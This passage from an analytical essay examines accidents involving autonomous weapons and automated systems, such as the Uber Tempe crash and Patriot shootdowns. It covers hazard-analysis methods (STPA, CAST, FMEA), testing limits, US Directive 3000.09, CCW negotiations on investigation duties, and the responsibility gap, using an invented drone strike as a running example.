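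Ding's second case is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. Ding accepts that the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better. He attributes the false missile track to several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters, a problem that would have been hard to discover during development.

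In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let sailors in different parts of the ship take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

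In the successful case, the Kabul airlift of August 2021, the number of flights overloaded a planning tool built by Kessel Run, a software team within the US Air Force. The team had developed the tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users, and corrected it within 12 hours.

These cases are good evidence that somebody often knew about a hazard long before the accident, but weaker evidence that the waterfall model causes accidents. If most American military software was built in waterfall projects, then so was most of the software that never hurt anyone, and one would expect to find a waterfall project behind almost any accident, even if the model played no part. The airlift lasted 17 days, and its software scheduled flights rather than firing missiles. Ding points out this difference in stakes and doubts that continuous releases would suit nuclear command and control. Each release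 is also an update that can go wrong, as one did at Knight Capital.

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, also thinks that people look for the danger in the wrong place. He wrote the study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He compares the debate about autonomous weapons to safety at the oil company BP, where the chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. The common fears were that AI would destroy the world, that it could not tell soldiers from civilians, and that nobody would be accountable. Lewis saw little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire from these. He was more worried about how forces test the technology, train people to use it and fit it into their operations.

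His argument rests partly on the state of the technology in 2018, and that part is now out of date, since some Russian drones appear to choose their own targets. He also argued that critics forget the larger process in which people plan, check and approve a weapon's use. This is a good reason to study the process, but it is only reassuring if the process works. On the Gettysburg, much of what went wrong was in the planning, the training and the change of watch.

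### Methods that start from failures

Engineers have several systematic ways to identify hazards in advance. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's parts and the ways each can fail, then work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the event to be avoided and asks what could cause it, joining the causes with "and" and "or" gates until the branches end in basic events, usually component failures. Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

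Both methods are good at finding weak parts, but they can miss accidents in which no part fails. An analyst doing an FMEA of the lost-link logic in the invented strike would probably write down that the logic might not detect a lost link, might report a loss when the link is fine, or might fail to continue the mission. But the grain truck was destroyed because the logic detected a real loss of signal and continued the mission. That was its specified function, so it would not appear in a list of failures.

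An analyst could add the missing cause to a fault tree by including "a ridge blocks the radio" as a basic event. Experienced analysts do add such events, but the method gives them little help in thinking of them because it focuses on what could break.

### STPA in four steps

STAMP, Leveson's accident model, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a "process model", its current picture of the process. If this picture is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still cause harm. Most of the assumptions in the earlier examples are process models or parts of them.

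System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on this model. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), and the invented drone is simple enough to illustrate them.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The army wants to avoid killing civilians, and it also wants to avoid losing its own soldiers because enemy supplies got through. One hazard is that the drone attacks something nobody has confirmed as military. The matching safety constraint is that it must never attack without such confirmation.
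2. **Draw the control structure.** Headquarters directs the commander, the commander directs the drone's software, and the software directs the weapon. Images and link status come back the other way. The drawing already exposes a gap, because nothing informs the commander what the drone will do if the link drops.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could be dangerous. The table below does this for the lost-link logic's command to go on attacking without approval.
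4. **Find out how each could happen.** The analyst asks why a controller would give that command, looking at its process model, its feedback and the instructions it receives.

| The command is unsafe if the logic... | Example |
|---|---|
| gives it | A ridge has cut off the radio and nobody has looked at the target |
| does not give it | The drone turns back under real jamming and ammunition reaches the enemy |
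| gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The signal drops for two seconds, just before the commander's refusal arrives |
| keeps it in force too long or ends it too soon | The link returns but the drone continues to attack without approval |

The first row describes the fatal strike, and the analyst reached it without assuming that any part had failed. The fourth step then leads to the assumption behind the strike, which is that a lost link means jamming. The drone's logic has no feedback to distinguish jamming from a ridge blocking the signal. The commander is also a controller, so the analyst has to ask what she believes when the link drops, and will find that she expects the drone to come home.

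Several requirements follow from this analysis. For example, the drone could refuse to start a new attack without a link, and the commander's display could show before take-off what the drone will do if it loses the link. But as the second row shows, the first requirement would also prevent the drone from starting new attacks when an enemy jams the link. STPA identifies this conflict but does not resolve it.

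The analysis would be less certain to uncover the misleading score of 0.98. In the fourth step, the analyst asks how the planner's information about a truck could be wrong, but someone taking part would still have to know that the score depended on the local traffic. The method also gives no probabilities, so it offers little help in deciding which of many scenarios to deal with first.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and FMEA to the same forward collision avoidance system, which brakes a car before it hits something. The two methods produced broadly similar results, though FMEA found more hazards caused by component failures and STPA found more caused by software errors. The theory might lead one to expect a bigger difference. But the study covered only one system of moderate size, and the researchers had already published their STPA analysis when they compared the two methods,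 so what they learned from that analysis may have influenced the FMEA. They also had no complete list of the real hazards to check either method against.

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim in their handbook, that in the comparisons they know of, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. Leveson also reports that an STPA analysis of the American missile defence system found so many ways of launching an interceptor by mistake that the government delayed testing and deployment for six months. These results are impressive, but they come from the method's inventor. It would be reasonable to use FMEA for a weapon's parts and STPA for how they combine, since neither costs much compared with the weapon.

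### What tests can and cannot establish

Testing cannot replace analysis, because a weapon can meet too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Suppose that only 20 yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether it is raining, whether the link is up and whether civilians are nearby. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

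Testers don't have to try every combination of all 20 conditions. Many software faults occur when just two conditions coincide, and eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two. The invented strike needed at least three: mostly civilian traffic, a broken link, and a commander who had trained on an older model. Testing every combination of three is also practical, but few testers would have put the commander's earlier training on the list of conditions.

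Repeating a test has limits of its own. If a weapon fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 0.01. So after 300 perfect trials, the weapon may still fail about once in a hundred uses. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3/n. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

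Even this holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and trials are often less varied than they look. Shortly after the Vincennes disaster, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the Aegis tests. Ding recounts that threats came only from a predictable area and that aircraft left the test zone just before a test began, so crews could "deduce the general direction, timing, and type of the test threats".

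The same formula shows why Sagan and his critics could not settle their argument. If each of the Cold War's roughly 45 years counts as one trial, the absence of an accidental nuclear war is compatible with a yearly risk of over 6%.

Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but a simulated world contains only what its makers put into it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robot arm meant to catch space debris. Some of its requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed then exposed the limitations of the hardware.

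### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Even if nobody can test every condition in advance, a system can check some of its assumptions during use, which engineers call run-time monitoring. They write an assumption as a condition on things the system can measure, add a small program that checks it continuously, and specify what happens if it stops being true. For the debris-catching arm, the researchers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as collisions and grip force. When they deliberately introduced faults, the monitors could detect them.

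A monitor might have saved the grain truck. The drone cannot measure what share of the trucks is military, but it can count how many its recogniser flags. The recogniser flags about 48.5% of trucks at the front, where half are military, and about 2.9% in the valley. The planner's threshold requires at least 16% of trucks to be military, which corresponds to a flag rate of about 17%. The designers could therefore program the drone to hold its fire unless the recogniser had flagged at least four of the previous 20 trucks. If the recogniser's errors are independent, this rule would allow an attack in the valley about 0.2% of the time. At the front, it would needlessly prevent one about as rarely.

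Checking for a dangerous assumption this way takes few resources, but the check relies on assumptions too. The drone cannot attack anything until 20 trucks have passed. If a civilian convoy consists of 20 trucks of the same unusual model, the recogniser may flag them all, and the monitor will let the attack go ahead. Somebody also has to pick the right thing to monitor. The Mars Polar Lander had a run-time check on its leg sensors, but the check looked for broken sensors and passed a healthy one.

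What a system does when a check fails matters as much as the check itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. For an attack drone, holding fire is usually a safe fallback, at least for civilians. A Patriot crew with a missile coming towards them has no similarly safe fallback, and neither did the computer that controlled the A320's spoilers in Warsaw.

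### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. UNIDIR borrowed its broad account of failure, which includes "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

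The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and retest them after changes. A weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or prompt for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, in addition to the usual legal review.

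Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft must not select new targets for itself when it loses communications. The invented drone's designers therefore could not have classified it as semi-autonomous and would have had to submit it to the senior officials, who might still not have asked about ridges. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from senior approval if a human supervises them, including those that protect bases from sudden missile attacks. Patriot does a similar job, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon involved in two of the best-documented accidents.

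Critics have attacked the policy from both sides. Lawfare reports that the purpose of the senior review was unclear even inside the Pentagon, where some leaders treated it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems, and that the 2023 update was mainly meant to clarify it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep up with advances in AI. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. Annual reviews could help if officials use them to check which old assumptions still hold, but officials could equally use them to loosen the rules each year.

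In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let people intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

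The most useful proposal for interaction accidents may be a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they can reveal a false assumption before it kills anyone. But units would have to report them honestly, and Sagan found that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons often played down their own. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

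## How can an accident be investigated when there is no broken part to find?

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that every accident investigation has to establish what happened, why, and what would prevent it next time. A cracked bolt makes this fairly easy, because the investigator can work out why it cracked and recommend a stronger one. If every part met its specification, what happened may be just as clear, but there can be dozens of lines of inquiry into why, and the investigator has to choose which to follow and how far.

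### Why a root cause is partly a choice

Many organisations teach their investigators to look for a "root cause", a single condition from which the rest of the accident followed. One popular technique, from Toyota's factories, is to ask "why?" about five times in a row.

In the invented strike on the grain truck, the drone destroyed the truck because nobody stopped the attack. Nobody stopped it because the commander thought the drone was flying home. She thought so because she had trained on an older model. Nobody had retrained her because the training school was still teaching last year's course. The root cause is therefore out-of-date training.

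Another investigator might answer the opening question by saying that the planner selected the truck. It did so because the truck had a score of 0.98. The score was that high because the recogniser's makers had measured its accuracy at the front. The army relied on the score in the valley because nobody had told the army that the score depended on the local traffic. This investigator would name poor documentation as the root cause instead.

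Both chains are correct. Most events have several causes, and each of those has several more. If each event has three causes, five rounds of "why?" can end in 3⁵ = 243 places, and an investigator using the technique reaches only one of them.

Leveson observed that investigators tend to stop looking for causes once they reach a person, often the last one who could have prevented the harm. Interaction accidents make this more likely. Investigators look for a departure from what should have happened, and they won't find one in a program that met its specification. But a person under pressure has nearly always broken some rule, or at least done something that looks unwise afterwards, and this stands out more when the machines worked well.

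What investigators find also depends on their theory of how accidents happen. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight were based on the theory that accidents come from chains of causes that join up, including hidden weaknesses in an organisation. Investigators tend to find causes that match the theory in their manual, and those causes then become the list of things to fix.

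This evidence comes from manuals, which investigators may not follow closely. But the same researchers later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many inquiries stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with an available remedy. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it also means that investigators tend to respond to new kinds of accidents with remedies they already have.

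Winfield and colleagues describe one of the most widely used accident theories, the "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model encourages investigators to look beyond the operator, because managers and regulators are slices too. It is less helpful when examining a single slice cannot reveal the hole, as with the recogniser's misleading score.

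### What CAST would ask about the grain truck

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), rests on her STAMP model, as STPA does. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts. Suppose investigators have established that the drone's recogniser, planner and lost-link logic all met their specifications.

1. **Collect the basic facts.** The investigators define the system, the loss and the hazard, and write a timeline that blames nobody. Where they draw the boundary matters a great deal. If the system is the drone alone, the inquiry is nearly over, since the drone did what it was built to do. They need to include the commander, her headquarters, the training school and the contractors.
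2. **Draw the control structure.** The drawing shows who was supposed to prevent an attack on an unconfirmed truck, what each of them could do about it, and what information reached them.
3. **Examine each controller.** Starting with those closest to the truck, the investigators ask what each person or program did and why it seemed right at the time.
4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** Some weaknesses belong to no single controller, such as poor communication or a change that nobody reviewed.
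5. **Recommend improvements.** Each recommendation needs somebody to carry it out and a way to check later whether it worked.

Most of the work is in the third part. The questions soon move away from the drone itself.

| Who | What the investigators would ask |
|---|---|
| Recogniser's makers | Who chose the trucks for the trials, and did anyone ask what a score of 0.98 meant? |
| Planner's makers | Why did they treat the score as a probability, and could they have checked? |
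| Lost-link designers | Who decided, on the army's behalf, that an unsupervised attack was acceptable? |
| Commander | What did her display show when the link dropped? |
| Headquarters | Would anything have warned the staff that moving the drone to the valley mattered? |
| Officials who approved the drone | Did they review the parts together or one at a time? |

The fourth part would probably produce the most useful finding. Three groups of engineers and an army each knew something the others needed, but nobody was responsible for keeping a list of the assumptions. When headquarters moved the drone to the valley, no rule required a new review, because neither its hardware nor its software had changed.

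Leveson advises investigators to start from the belief that people were trying to do a good job. This guards against hindsight bias and usually leads to better questions than "who broke the rules?" But it is only a working assumption. If a contractor had known about the misleading score and hidden it to win the order, an investigator too attached to the assumption might dismiss the deception as a communication problem.

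### Too many causes

Practitioners complain that systemic methods take a long time and produce a long list of causes without ranking them by importance. An organisation that receives 40 recommendations from an inquiry can also carry out the three easiest and claim that it has acted. In a study published in 2013, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries and concluded that there was a gap between the systemic methods researchers favour and the methods practitioners use.

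The best reply is that investigators can rank the remedies without ranking the causes. In the valley, the recogniser flags about 20 civilian trucks in every thousand vehicles. Suppose the radio is down for one flagged truck in ten, and the commander, reassured by the score of 0.98, wrongly approves a quarter of the civilian trucks she sees. The drone then destroys 2 civilian trucks without her approval and about 4.5 with it.

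| Remedy | Civilian trucks destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Turn back when the link drops | 4.5 |
| Teach the commander to distrust the score, so that she approves one in ten | 3.8 |
| Adjust the score to local traffic | 0 |

Adjusting the score prevents the most harm, even though the lost radio link is the most dramatic part of the story. It also reduces military effectiveness the most, because the planner would no longer select any truck in the valley, including the ten or so military ones.

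These numbers are invented. The complaint is still partly right, because CAST does not provide such estimates. Investigators would have to get them from flight records, and in many cases nobody will have kept any.

### The Uber test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) summarises and reanalyses them.

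| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detected Herzberg, then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classified her as a stationary "other" object in its lane and slightly altered its planned path |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classified her as a bicycle, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded, but the car did not brake hard |
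| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

The software predicted where an object was going partly from where it had been. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions. It also had no way to assign a destination to a pedestrian who crossed outside a marked crossing, although the operators regularly encountered such people.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so the car would not brake hard for false alarms. At 39 miles an hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. The police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear of the car, which takes less than half a second at an ordinary walking pace.

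The software was not designed to make an emergency stop once the delay was over and a crash was certain, because the designers assumed that the operator would step in. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems could have interfered with each other.

Vasquez had her eyes off the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked away 23 times in the last three minutes. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it.

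The NTSB also looked at Uber as a company. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no automatic check on whether operators were paying attention, no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for the safety of its road tests. It could try new software on public roads without first running a fixed set of track tests.

So a component did fail in Tempe, namely the human operator, Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. The software was closer to a component that worked but was wrongly specified. The most interesting problem was that the software's designers relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, while the operator seems to have relied on the car. Uber's cars had driven that circuit about 50,000 times, so operators had had plenty of opportunity to learn to trust them. If Vasquez's attention on that drive was typical, an operator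 would have been looking away in about a third of emergencies. Uber had no routine way of finding out how often its operators looked away.

The NTSB's conclusions show how hard it is to avoid naming a root cause, even after a broad investigation. Its reports customarily end with a statement of "probable cause". The one for Tempe begins with the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's light regulation. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, describing the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

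The criminal case was narrower still, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney decided there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Macrae reviewed 48 public documents on the crash, including NTSB material, Uber's own papers and detailed news reports. He coded the factors they described and grouped them into five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. The facts above fit easily under these headings. For example, the disabled Volvo brakes are structural, and the company's ignorance of how often operators looked away is epistemic. Operators also reportedly felt pressed to cover as many miles as possible, which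 is cultural.

The headings are a useful reminder to look in all five places. They are weaker as evidence about which risks matter most, because Macrae studied only one crash. He also deliberately coded the documents with existing theories of organisational accidents in mind, so Lundberg's warning that investigators find what they look for applies to Macrae's study too.

### What the investigator needs

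The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds in such detail because the car had recorded them. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, investigators would need at least the following.

| Evidence | What it could settle about the grain truck |
|---|---|
| Sensor logs | Whether the images were as clear as in the trials |
| Software and model versions | Whether this drone ran the programs that the army had tested |
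| Training and test data | What share of the trucks behind the 0.98 score were military |
| Mission settings | Who chose the valley, the target type and the 90% threshold |
| What the operator saw | Whether the commander's display showed that the drone would carry on |

The investigators would also need records of flights on which nothing went wrong. If a score of 0.98 is accurate, one flagged truck in fifty is civilian, so a single burnt grain truck doesn't show that the score is wrong. But suppose they use earlier recordings to identify five trucks that the recogniser flagged in the valley, and three were civilian. If the score were accurate, the chance of finding three or more would be less than one in 10,000. An inquiry that collects only the log of the fatal flight could easily miss this pattern.

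Winfield and colleagues propose that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would keep a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did. They write about robots that operate among people, such as care robots and self-driving cars, and imagine one that fails to raise the alarm when an elderly woman collapses at home. Without a recorder and an independent process for using it, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why.

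The idea carries over to weapons fairly well, and the amount of data need not be a problem. If a drone recorded its scores, link status and decisions in 200 bytes, ten times a second, a two-hour flight would produce about 14 megabytes. The drone could transmit the data during the flight at 16 kilobits a second, roughly the rate of a phone call. Video would take a few hundred times as much.

A recording can show that the recogniser gave the truck a score of 0.98, but not why the planner's makers trusted such scores. *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Andrew Williams and Paul Scharre, includes a more ambitious proposal by Tom Keeley, which he calls "decisional forensics", for systems whose internal reasoning an auditor can trace. Keeley runs a company that sells technology for automated decisions, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. But even a perfect trace of the drone's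 calculations would show each program working correctly. To find the mismatch, investigators would have to compare the trace with what the designers had assumed.

### Collecting evidence in a war

Conditions in Tempe were close to ideal for investigators. The car survived, a camera had filmed the operator, and a federal agency could examine the company's practices. Investigators in a war will seldom have such good evidence and access.

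A one-way drone destroys its own recorder when it explodes, but much of the evidence stays on the ground. The army can keep copies of the software, the training data and the mission settings, and it can record the commander's screen at the control station. For an interaction accident, these records may be more valuable than the drone's recorder, because the incompatible assumptions were already there before take-off.

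Jamming is a harder problem because a drone without a radio link can't send its log, so the logs are missing from exactly the flights that the lost-link logic controlled. If the army relied only on the logs it received, it would learn almost nothing about how that logic performs. Transmitting continuously also helps an enemy locate the drone.

The attacker's investigators usually can't visit the strike site, and those who can don't have the attacker's records. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators had the crash site and recovered hardware, but the Russian side had the mission orders. Neither side has much reason to share. There is also a legitimate military argument for secrecy, since an enemy who learned from a report that a drone mistakes ridges for jamming could exploit that error.

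Even the weapon's owner may not be able to examine all its software, because contractors protect their code as a trade secret. States are also wary of being required to share it. At a meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on 4 September 2026, Türkiye said that nothing in the group's report should require sharing source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. An army has the most leverage to demand access for accident investigators before it signs the contract.

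The group's drafts partly addressed evidence. The July 2026 draft required the weapons' functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes. In September, Chile complained that the revised draft no longer gave explainability the same status as the other three, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Traceability probably helps an investigator more than explainability does. Someone who knows which version of which program produced the score can rerun it on other images, even if nobody can explain how the network reached its answer.

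It may not be obvious what the weapon was. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this combination can change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon. An investigator would have to reconstruct the combination that existed at the moment of the attack before asking whether its parts were compatible. If each unit keeps only its own logs, with its own clock, the reconstruction could take weeks.

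### Why air forces run two inquiries

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent the next accident, and it can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. An accident board gathers evidence for legal claims, possible discipline and the public. It receives the physical evidence and the recordings, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's reasoning. Civil aviation separates these purposes in a similar way. Winfield and colleagues explain that investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, so that staff feel able to speak openly.

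The separation is especially important in an interaction accident, because much of the crucial evidence is what people believed. No recorder captured the commander's belief that the drone was on its way home. Telling the truth would help investigators find the mismatch, but it would also mean admitting that she didn't know how her own weapon worked. If she might be court-martialed, her lawyer would sensibly advise her to say nothing.

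Under this arrangement, victims' families may never see the fullest explanation, and an armed force can use confidentiality to hide its own mistakes. The public usually sees the report used in deciding who was responsible, while the one focused on prevention stays secret. This may be another reason people think of accidents in terms of culprits.

Pentagon rules treat friendly fire differently, requiring commanders to open a legal investigation into every incident but making a separate safety investigation optional. The Navy's published investigation of the shootdown by the USS Gettysburg both judged the captain's decision and examined the faulty equipment. It still gave a detailed account of the weeks before the shootdown, so combining the two kinds of investigation doesn't always ruin an inquiry, though there is no way to know what witnesses left out.

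### Does anyone have to investigate?

International humanitarian law (IHL) requires some investigations, mostly when someone suspects a crime. The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people accused of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of civilians, and bring them to court. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities where necessary. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

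In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published guidelines that also cover less serious cases. They recommend a criminal investigation where there is reason to suspect a war crime and an administrative one for other possible violations. An administrative investigation can look at training, equipment and procedures, which makes it better suited to interaction accidents. But the guidelines are not binding, and they too are about violations.

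A paragraph in the CCW group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and take "appropriate action" after incidents with autonomous weapons that "may involve violations of IHL". The text was provisional, and the paragraph later became weaker. According to the United Nations, the group's Chair presented a version on 3 September 2026 that was reduced to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

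That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer mentioned investigation, reporting or appropriate action. It now required mechanisms without making clear what they were for. Britain suggested saying they were for "addressing" incidents. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because, in its view, no such legal obligation currently existed. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama wanted to keep "must".

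The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In November, countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). States may therefore still revisit the wording of a duty to investigate.

Read literally, the limit in the December text would leave out accidents in which nobody suspects a violation. A mistaken attack on civilians does not automatically violate IHL if the attackers took the precautions the law requires. The army could check that the drone met its specification and the commander followed her orders, and decide there was nothing to investigate.

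The word "may" can reasonably be read to cover nearly every case in which a weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to attack, because somebody might have failed to take a required precaution and only an investigation can rule this out. A conscientious state would probably read it this way. But the mechanisms are "internal", so the state whose weapon caused the harm would also decide whether a violation was possible, and it would have an obvious reason to decide that it wasn't.

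The defence doesn't work at all for friendly fire, because a mistaken attack on one's own troops is not normally a violation of IHL. If the Black Hawk, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns had involved autonomous weapons, the paragraph would probably not have required an inquiry into any of them. It also wouldn't cover a drone that picked the wrong truck and missed. Yet a flaw that first harms a state's own soldiers, or nobody, may later harm civilians. The omission is odd because, two paragraphs earlier, the same draft recommends training and clear displays to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements".

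States could avoid the difficulty by requiring an investigation whenever certain events occur, even if nobody suspects or alleges a crime. IHL already does this for prisoners of war. Under the Third Geneva Convention, the state holding a prisoner must immediately open an official inquiry if he dies of an unknown cause, or if a guard or anyone else kills or seriously injures him. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could cover every known unintended engagement, whoever the victims were.

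An army that launches thousands of drones a week wouldn't need to hold a full inquiry into each mistake. England's health service records over 2 million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. Winfield and colleagues note that local staff in such industries handle most investigations within days or weeks. But local investigators usually look only inside their own organisation. A drone squadron's safety officer could find out that the commander expected the drone to turn back, but would probably need a national body's help to learn that the recogniser's makers had tested it on the wrong mix of trucks.

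## Who deserves blame when everyone acted reasonably?

An inquiry into the grain truck could explain everything that happened without blaming anyone. If the driver died, his family would probably still ask whose fault it was. The answer depends on what people could control and what they knew or should have known.

### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gives a common version of the conditions for blame. A person is responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle does not know what she is injecting, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning cannot control the car.

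Neither excuse works if the person alone is responsible for needing it. A driver who has skipped every inspection for ten years can't use brake failure as an excuse, because she had control earlier and didn't use it.

In an interaction accident, everyone may have an excuse of this kind.

| Who | What they could control | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's makers | How they calculated the score | That the planner would treat it as a probability wherever the drone went |
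| Planner's makers | The 90% threshold | That the score came from trials with far more military traffic |
| Lost-link designers | What the drone does without a link | That commanders expected it to turn back |
| Headquarters | Where the drone went | That most flagged trucks in the valley would be civilian |
| Commander | Approvals, while the radio worked | That the drone could attack without her |

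Their excuses are not equally good, and people often say "everyone acted reasonably" when they mean only that nobody acted very unreasonably. The lost-link designers knew that the drone might attack with nobody watching, so it was fair to expect them to make sure every commander knew too. The recogniser's makers should have known that such a score depends on the mix of traffic, which is textbook statistics. The commander could have learned the truth by asking one question, but she had no particular reason to ask it.

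Slight carelessness by several people can kill someone, and the blame they deserve need not match the harm. People who expect it to match will feel that some blame is missing, and may then conclude that there is a gap in responsibility or assign the missing blame to one person.

### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias argues that machines that learn upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its maker specified accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual lets her predict what it will do. If the machine departs from its specification, the maker is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle that burned normally is to blame, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is.

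1. It is unjust to hold a person responsible for what a machine does unless she has enough control over it.
2. Machines that learn while they work change their own behaviour, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict how.
3. Often nobody can supervise them either, because they work too fast or have information that the operator lacks.
4. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control.
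5. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do their work. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker can reply that the lift can't learn without making errors, and that nobody could have predicted this one.

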